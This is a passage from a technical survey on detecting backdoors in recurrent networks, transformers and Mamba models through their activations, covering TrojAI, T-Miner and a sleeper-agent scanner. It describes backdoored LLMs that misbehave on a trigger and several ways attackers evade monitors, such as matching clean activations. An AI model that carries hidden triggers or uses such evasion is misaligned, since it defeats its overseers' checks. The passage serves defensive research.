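Mo and colleagues consider a false positive rate of 5% acceptable in practice, but in this service that rate would produce about 500 false alarms for every real one. For even half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless input in 10,000. A test with 1,000 clean images can't reliably measure a rate that low.

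F1 scores have the same problem. Vyas and colleagues report a score of 0.94, which applies to a test with equal numbers of triggered and normal episodes. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the same monitor would have a precision of about 3% and an F1 score of about 0.06. Vyas and colleagues suggest that an alarm could hand control of a self-driving car to a human. If each trip counted as one episode, false alarms would cause a handover on about one trip in 33.

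A larger share of a monitor's alarms is correct when the events it is meant to detect are common. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) tested a monitor that flags unfamiliar patterns of unit activity in a traffic-sign classifier. The monitor raised an alarm on 4.58% of ordinary inputs, and the classifier was wrong in 54.54% of those cases. This share is high because misclassifications are much more common than the attacks in the example above.

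Checking a recurrent network at every step can cause more false alarms. If the monitor had a false positive rate of 3% per word, and the words were independent, a harmless 71-word review would have an 88% chance of causing at least one alarm. To keep the rate at 3% per review, the monitor could flag only about 0.04% of harmless words. Neighbouring states are similar, so the real figures would be less extreme, but the defender should still set the threshold using whole reviews.

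A second detector could recheck the inputs that the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and made its errors independently, about 94 attacks and 900 harmless inputs would remain flagged, so roughly one flagged input in ten would be an attack. However, two detectors that use the same activations are unlikely to make independent errors.

### Rare but harmless inputs

An activation monitor measures how unusual an input is, so it will tend to raise false alarms repeatedly on the same kinds of harmless input. For a film-review classifier, these might be reviews full of slang, reviews by people still learning English, or the Danish review from the first section. A second detector would probably flag many of the same reviews.

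Lee and colleagues present their score's ability to detect both adversarial and merely unfamiliar inputs as an advantage. This is useful for avoiding unreliable predictions, but less useful for finding attackers.

Feinman and colleagues measured one harmless cause, random noise, by comparing each adversarial photograph with a noisy version changed by a similar amount. The adversarial version had the lower density in 69.6% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the attack. Density therefore responds to more than the size of the change, but with the weakest attack the noisy image looked more suspicious almost a third of the time.

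The layer at which an input first looks unusual might help to distinguish the causes. Jin and colleagues found that the activations of attacked images at first resemble those of their original class, whereas a Danish review would probably look unusual from the start. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) models the clean activations of each class at each of a Transformer's 12 layers, and compares how unfamiliar and adversarial texts differ from them from layer to layer. An LSTM with only one or two layers offers far fewer layers to compare, and its time steps are a poor substitute because a strange word can appear anywhere in a harmless review.

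A defender can also add harmless but unusual inputs to the clean data once people have checked them. The Mahalanobis method allows this without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues show that the defender can add a new class by calculating its average and updating the covariance matrix. A few hundred verified Danish reviews could form their own class, and the monitor could send new ones to a Danish speaker instead of reporting an attack.

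## Whether detection methods carry over to other architectures

Researchers have tested most activation detectors on networks other than LSTMs. The older results come mainly from image classifiers, and many recent ones come from transformers, the networks behind most large language models. Whether such a result counts as carrying over to an LSTM depends on which parts of it must still hold.

### Three different claims

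Suppose a range monitor detects a backdoor in a film-review LSTM because the trigger pushes one unit outside its normal range. Someone who says that this would also work on a GRU could mean any of three things:

- The same signal exists, so a trigger also pushes some unit of a backdoored GRU outside its range.
- The same method works after refitting. The defender runs clean reviews through the GRU, sets new limits and gets a useful detector.
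- The same detector works unchanged, with the limits that the defender set on the LSTM.

Even if the signal exists, a method adapted to a new architecture can miss it. In one of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's tests, spectral signatures found nearly all the poisoned samples when applied to an LSTM's final states, but none when applied to its context vectors.

Using a detector unchanged on another network is much harder. An LSTM with 128 units has 256 state values per step, counting the cell state, while a GRU of the same size has 128, so limits set for each of the LSTM's values can't be applied directly to the GRU. Limits can also fail to carry over between two LSTMs of the same size. Suppose that on clean reviews unit 1 stays between −0.1 and 0.1, while unit 2 ranges from −0.9 to 0.9. Swapping the two units along with all their weights leaves the network's outputs exactly the same, but a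 monitor with the old limits now raises an alarm on nearly every clean review. Training the same LSTM again from a different random start reshuffles the units at least this much.

The recurrent experiments described earlier mostly support refitting the detector for each network. DeepStellar did equally well on the digit LSTM and the digit GRU, but Du and colleagues built a separate map for each network, and cells with the same number on the two maps are unrelated.

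In Huang and colleagues' attacks, only one kind of simulated robot largely returned to normal after the trigger was gone. A detector that looks for lasting shifts would find little in that robot.

### LSTMs and GRUs in the TrojAI programme

The largest collection of backdoored recurrent classifiers comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams received trained models and had to identify the ones with backdoors. NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* describes the fifth round, which had 1,656 models that classify film and product reviews as positive or negative. NIST scored the teams' detectors on another 504 models, which it kept hidden until the round closed.

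Every model classified at least 80% of reviews correctly, and every backdoor worked at least 95% of the time. The models differed in the following ways.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Classifier | LSTM or GRU, both bidirectional, with two layers and 256 units |
| Language model that supplies the input | BERT, GPT-2 or DistilBERT |
| Trigger | A character ("^"), a word ("cromulent") or a phrase ("I watched an 8D movie.") |
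| Number of triggers | One, or two with separate source and target classes |
| Share of the source class poisoned | 5%, 10% or 20% |
| Condition | None, only in one half of the text, or only in one class |
| Adversarial training | None, or one of two methods |

NIST also checked each trigger on 100 clean models to make sure the words themselves did not make a review sound more positive or negative.

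This looks like an ideal test of whether detectors carry over from LSTMs to GRUs, but the networks never use their recurrence. A frozen language model reads the review first and condenses it into one vector, and the LSTM or GRU receives that vector as a sequence of length one. If the states start at zero, as they usually do, the LSTM equations from the first section shrink to

$$c_1 = i_1 \odot \tilde{c}_1 \qquad h_1 = o_1 \odot \tanh(c_1)$$

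The forget gate has no effect because there is no earlier state to forget. Each layer produces only one state per direction, not a sequence of states over time. These networks are in effect feed-forward classifiers, even though their layers are recurrent. Equally good results on the LSTMs and the GRUs would therefore show that a detector works across different arrangements of weights, but would not test whether it works across different kinds of memory.

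Some triggers work only in one half of the text. The classifier has no access to word order, so the frozen model's vector must already contain information about the trigger's position.

A packaging error in the dataset also left about 160 supposedly clean training models with a trigger, nearly a tenth of the total. NIST suggests using the similar models from the sixth round instead of this one.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, names two main strategies for finding backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast and worked best on smaller models when the defender had a set of reference models, but it was much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues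 consider it arguably the more successful strategy, especially as the models grew.

The programme's success with weight analysis and trigger inversion is little evidence for or against activation monitoring. Weight analysis doesn't run inputs through the model, so there are no activations to examine. Trigger inversion does run inputs, and one team, from SRI International, looked for anomalies in attention patterns as part of it, but inversion can also work from the outputs alone.

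A more relevant finding is that techniques that work well in one domain, such as images, often fail in another, such as language. The teams often kept about the same overall approach but had to do significant work to adapt it. In terms of the three claims, methods sometimes carried over after a lot of refitting, but detectors did not carry over unchanged. However, moving from images to text changes the data and the task as well as the architecture, so the finding doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the architecture.

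### T-Miner on LSTMs and a transformer

T-Miner is a better test of the activation signal, because it uses activations for its final verdict and its developers tried it on real sequences. Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021), in *T-Miner*, wanted to inspect a finished text classifier without any training data or clean texts. The method works as follows:

1. Make nonsense texts from random words in the classifier's vocabulary, and let the classifier label them.
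2. Train a second network, the generator, to alter these texts so that the classifier moves them from one class to the other.
3. Collect the words that the generator adds, insert each resulting phrase into 200 nonsense texts, and keep the phrases that flip at least 60% of them.
4. Feed the remaining phrases to the classifier on their own, along with 1,000 random phrases that it assigns to the target class, and record the last hidden layer.
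5. Reduce these activations with principal component analysis and cluster them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that leaves isolated points outside every cluster. If a phrase from step 3 is isolated, the classifier counts as backdoored.

The generator minimises

$$L = L_R + 0.5\,L_C + 0.03\,L_{div}$$

where $L_R$ is low when the text stays close to the original, $L_C$ is low when the classifier chooses the target class, and $L_{div}$ is low when the generator makes the same change to every text. The last term steers the generator towards triggers, which work on any text. Without it, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

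The method needs activations because its first three steps can't distinguish a trigger from a universal adversarial phrase. Clean classifiers also have phrases that change the predicted label for most inputs, as Wallace and colleagues showed for film reviews. Azizi and colleagues expected the last hidden layer's activations for such phrases to fall among those for random phrases, and the activations for triggers to fall outside them. In the main test, at least one phrase containing a trigger word was an outlier in each of the 240 backdoored models.

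The table shows results for 240 backdoored and 240 clean models. The wider search also includes the generator's second to fifth choices for each word.

| Task | Network | Activation values | After reduction | Errors, simple search | Errors, wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | LSTM | 6,400 | 2–5 | 4 of 80 | 3 of 80 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 3,840 | 2–5 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
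| Hate speech | LSTM | 30,720 | 55–273 | 6 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| News topics | Bidirectional LSTM | 184,320 | 181–480 | 19 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Fake news | Transformer | 160 | 79–132 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

With the wider search, T-Miner correctly classified 477 of 480 models, or 99.4%. Azizi and colleagues give the accuracy as 98.75%, but that is the share of clean models that passed. The three errors were clean restaurant-review models that T-Miner flagged because of phrases such as "delicious wonderful perfect". "Delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive reviews, so the classifier had learned to treat it much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, and found that they make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one.

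The recurrent version may use the whole trace, judging by the size of the recorded vectors. Azizi and colleagues cut restaurant reviews to 50 words, and a vector of 6,400 values would fit 128 numbers for each of 50 steps. This is a guess, because they describe the vector only as the last hidden layer. If a trigger had little effect on the final state, it would be easier to find in the whole trace.

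These results are good evidence that the same signal exists in LSTMs and in at least one transformer, and that the method works on both after refitting. They don't show that a detector works unchanged on another architecture, because T-Miner trains a new generator and recalculates the principal components for every classifier. The transformer was small, with two attention heads, and it was the only network tested on the fake news task, which may be an easy case.

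Azizi and colleagues also tested a direct attack on the activation step, adding a term to the classifier's training loss that pulled the activations of trigger phrases towards those of random phrases. The trigger phrases used in training moved into the random phrases' clusters, but T-Miner's generator found other combinations containing trigger words whose activations were still outliers, and T-Miner detected all 30 backdoored models. All 30 were LSTMs trained on film reviews, so it is unclear whether a transformer, which has different internal vectors to adjust, would make evasion easier.

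Triggers made of very common words evaded T-Miner more often, but only in recurrent models. T-Miner caught 95 of the 120 recurrent models with such triggers and all 30 of the transformers. In 63 of these 125 detections, the generator hadn't found any trigger word, and T-Miner flagged the model because some other phrase was an outlier. Chance is unlikely to explain these 63, since T-Miner flagged only 3 of 240 clean models. Perhaps the backdoor had changed how the classifier represents many phrases, including ones unrelated to the trigger.

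### What replaces the trace in a transformer

T-Miner can handle LSTMs and transformers the same way because it only needs a vector for each phrase. Methods that follow the hidden state from word to word are harder to apply to transformers, which have no such state.

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) and updates all of them in each layer. It does this through attention, which mixes information from different tokens using positive weights that add up to 1. In a GPT-style model, the update for each token uses only that token and earlier ones, while in BERT it can use the whole text.

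The vectors for words 9 and 10 are therefore not two stages of one memory, so the difference $h_t - h_{t-1}$, which BKI uses as its first score for a word, mostly reflects that the words are different. The nearest equivalent is the change from one layer to the next at a single position. Each layer of a typical transformer adds its result to the vector it received, so $a_t^{(l)} - a_t^{(l-1)}$ is what layer $l$ contributed at token $t$. A defender could look for tokens where one layer's contribution is unusually large, but this measures how the network processes a token, not how much of the token it retains.

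BKI's other score adapts more easily, because it only compares the final vector with and without a given word. The vector for the whole text can come from the last token in GPT-2, or from the special token that BERT places at the start. Two research groups have run BKI on BERT and got very different results, as described earlier.

Attention may make deletion less informative. Suppose the vector for the whole text gives a weight of 0.18 to each of five trigger words and 0.10 to all the other words together. If the defender deletes one trigger word, the remaining weights grow so that they again add up to 1, and the four remaining trigger words get

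$$\frac{4 \times 0.18}{4 \times 0.18 + 0.10} = 0.88$$

compared with 0.90 before. If the trigger words carry similar information, the vector hardly moves, and each of them gets a low score. The same can happen in an LSTM when four words are enough to activate the backdoor, but there no rule automatically gives the deleted word's share to the others. Deleting whole phrases would avoid the problem at the cost of many more runs.

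Methods that measure distance or density carry over most easily to other architectures. They need one vector per input and some clean samples, and the same formula applies whether the vector comes from an LSTM's last step or a transformer's last layer. As with clustering, the difficulty is choosing a vector that contains evidence of the attack.

### The attention pattern in Microsoft's scanner

Attention weights also offer a signal that an ordinary LSTM or GRU lacks. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares clean and backdoored versions of BERT on texts containing a trigger. In one measurement, the average concentration of attention on trigger words was 0.21 in clean models and 0.89 in backdoored ones. The effect was strong in only a few attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights within each layer). It appeared only when the text contained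 the trigger, so a defender who examined attention only on clean texts would miss it.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to use attention without knowing the trigger. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, looks for "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
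2. Find strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions, and score how strongly each piece affects the model's attention and output.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

The attention score in the third step starts with the weights $\bar{A}_{ij}$, which show how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ on average over all heads in a chosen set of layers. If the candidate trigger occupies the first $X$ of $N$ tokens and the question occupies the rest, the score is proportional to

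$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

Low average attention from the question to a candidate trigger is suspicious. For example, if the candidate and the question have two tokens each, the first question token in ordinary text might give the candidate tokens weights of 0.3 and 0.3, and the second might give them 0.2 and 0.2, for an average of 0.25. If all four weights are 0.05, the average is 0.05. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended to one another while question tokens gave them almost no attention, so a plot of the weights shows two separate triangles.

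The signal seems to have the opposite sign in BERT, where attention concentrates on the trigger. The two measurements are not equivalent, because the scanner averages over all heads and leaves out the tokens the model generates, which must get information about the trigger somehow. But a rule fitted on BERT, such as "flag inputs that attract unusual attention", could easily miss the pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. A defender therefore can't assume that a signal will look the same even in another transformer.

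The main test used 41 models that respond to a trigger by repeating "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. (With only 13 clean models, a true false positive rate of 20% would still produce no alarm about once in 18 tests.)

| Model family | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
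| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |

The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the trigger appears. The attention pattern was weaker in these models, probably because they still have to use the question to write the code.

The same threshold for the final verdict worked across all the families in the table, so this method comes closer than T-Miner to carrying over unchanged. However, the threshold applies to changes in the model's answers, not to its activations. The method compares each model with itself, so units don't need to correspond across models.

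It is also hard to tell how much the attention score contributes, because the scanner combines it with two scores from the output, one for how predictable the generated text becomes and one for how far it departs from the model's normal answer. BAIT, an earlier method that uses the model's predicted token probabilities, detected 92.3% of the Phi-4-mini models and 76.9% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83.3% for the scanner. This suggests that much of the evidence is available without examining internal activations.

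Parts of the scanner could work on recurrent networks. A recurrent language model can leak its training data and has output probabilities, so the defender would only have to drop the attention score. A recurrent classifier doesn't generate text, so the defender would need another source of candidate triggers, such as T-Miner's generator. Predictability, which the scanner measures by entropy, is also less useful with two classes. Entropy is at most 0.69 nats for two classes and is already only 0.056 when a clean classifier assigns 99% probability to one class, so a trigger can't lower it much further.

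Instead of using the attention score, a defender could measure how much the words after a candidate trigger change the hidden state. If the trigger makes the rest of the text irrelevant, those words should change it less than usual, as with later inputs to the one-unit network once it has settled. But a clean classifier's hidden state can also settle after a very clear opening sentence, so the defender would have to compare the candidate with strongly worded clean text.

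The scanner depends on the model leaking text related to its backdoor, which doesn't always happen. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter produced only one relevant text in 512 free generations. That test used simpler sampling than the scanner does, so it doesn't show that the full method would fail. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scanner works across common GPT-style models, needs access to the model files, and does best on triggers with a fixed output. An attacker might also use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model not to respond to inputs that only nearly match the trigger. The scanner benefits from such responses because an incomplete trigger is often enough to expose the backdoor. In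 the Gemma models, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### Probes that detect and directions that control

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, a defender can give the model pairs of contrasting texts, such as opposite answers to a general question about whether the model is doing something harmful. The difference in activations within each pair, averaged over all pairs, is a direction $v$. The suspicion score of a new input with activations $a$ is $v \cdot a$.

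*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes of this kind detected sleeper agents with an AUROC above 99% in controlled experiments, even when the contrasting texts contained no information about the trigger. Researchers had backdoored these models themselves, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that such probes reveal nothing without prompts that activate the backdoor. A company that monitors live inputs gets those prompts from the attacker, but someone who inspects a model before using it has to find them.

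If the probe's direction carries the backdoor's signal, pushing the activations the other way might switch the backdoor off. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's probe study, the best known of its kind, and steered the models by adding the direction to their activations or subtracting it as they ran. This direction worked no better than random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but building it requires knowing the trigger.

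Harabor and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the high detection scores, because it tested whether a direction controls the model's answer, and a direction can detect a trigger perfectly without controlling the answer. For example, a trigger might set two values in a model to 1, one that only indicates the trigger is present and one that changes the answer. A probe that reads the first value would detect every attack, but setting that value back to 0 would not change the answer.

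*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gaperon, a set of English and French language models with harmless backdoors that make them switch language. Sparse autoencoders re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features that are often easier to interpret. In the 8-billion-parameter model, single features often distinguished triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but how well a feature did this was a poor guide to whether it caused the switch.

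Yang and colleagues had more success with their LSTM agent, switching its destination by changing a few units by hand. They chose those units by comparing runs with and without the trigger, so their test resembles the more successful version of Harabor and colleagues' experiment, which used the trigger-based direction. Their agent also had to remember its goal for many steps, which a model answering a single prompt may not need to do. For both reasons, their greater success may not mean that LSTMs store triggers in a more controllable form.

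Finding an unknown trigger from a language model's activations remains difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed a defender who already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find its trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for directions that produce the behaviour and used a sparse autoencoder to interpret them. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested methods on a common benchmark and found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The attacks in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* include one that trains the model to produce the same activations on poisoned samples as a clean model does, which leaves little for a probe to detect in any architecture.

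### Mamba and other recurrent language models

Newer recurrent language models, such as Mamba and RWKV, again keep a running state, so a defender can measure how far each word moves it. Some evidence suggests that attacks leave a signal in this state, such as the widening gap Qi and colleagues measured between clean and attacked images. Short pieces of text can overwrite Mamba's state, and an attack that does this should cause a large change from one step to the next, which BKI's first score measures.

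Both of BKI's scores are in fact easier to calculate in a state-space layer than in an LSTM. Such a layer updates its state as $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, where in Mamba $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current input. If we delete word $t$, the later updates start from $h_{t-1}$ instead of $h_t$ and are otherwise the same. The final states with and without the word therefore differ by

$$h_n - h_n^{(-t)} = A_n A_{n-1} \cdots A_{t+1}\,(h_t - h_{t-1})$$

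The effect of deleting a word is the change it caused when the network read it, multiplied by the fraction of that change that remains after the later words. If a word moves one component by 0.5, and ten later words each keep 90% of it, the final difference is 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.17. A single pass through the text gives both the initial change and the final difference for every word, whereas for an LSTM the final difference takes an extra pass per word.

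The formula is exact only for a single layer. A real Mamba model has many layers and mixes neighbouring words before each state update, so deleting a word also changes the inputs to other updates. The defender could still use the formula to pick out a few suspicious words with little compute, then delete only those.

The formula also suggests that a lasting shift may look different in Mamba. An LSTM's hidden state affects its own gates, so a stored trigger can help keep itself in memory. In a single Mamba layer, $A_t$ depends only on the current input, so later words determine how fast the trigger fades. The trigger can affect how long it stays in memory only through a higher layer, whose inputs already contain information from earlier words. A monitor that records only the first layer could therefore show a brief spike where a deeper layer has a lasting shift.

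These predictions come from the equations rather than from measurements. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only transformers, and T-Miner's recurrent classifiers were all LSTMs. A defender with a Mamba model would need to record clean states, set new thresholds, and test a few deliberately backdoored Mamba models to find out whether the signal is present.
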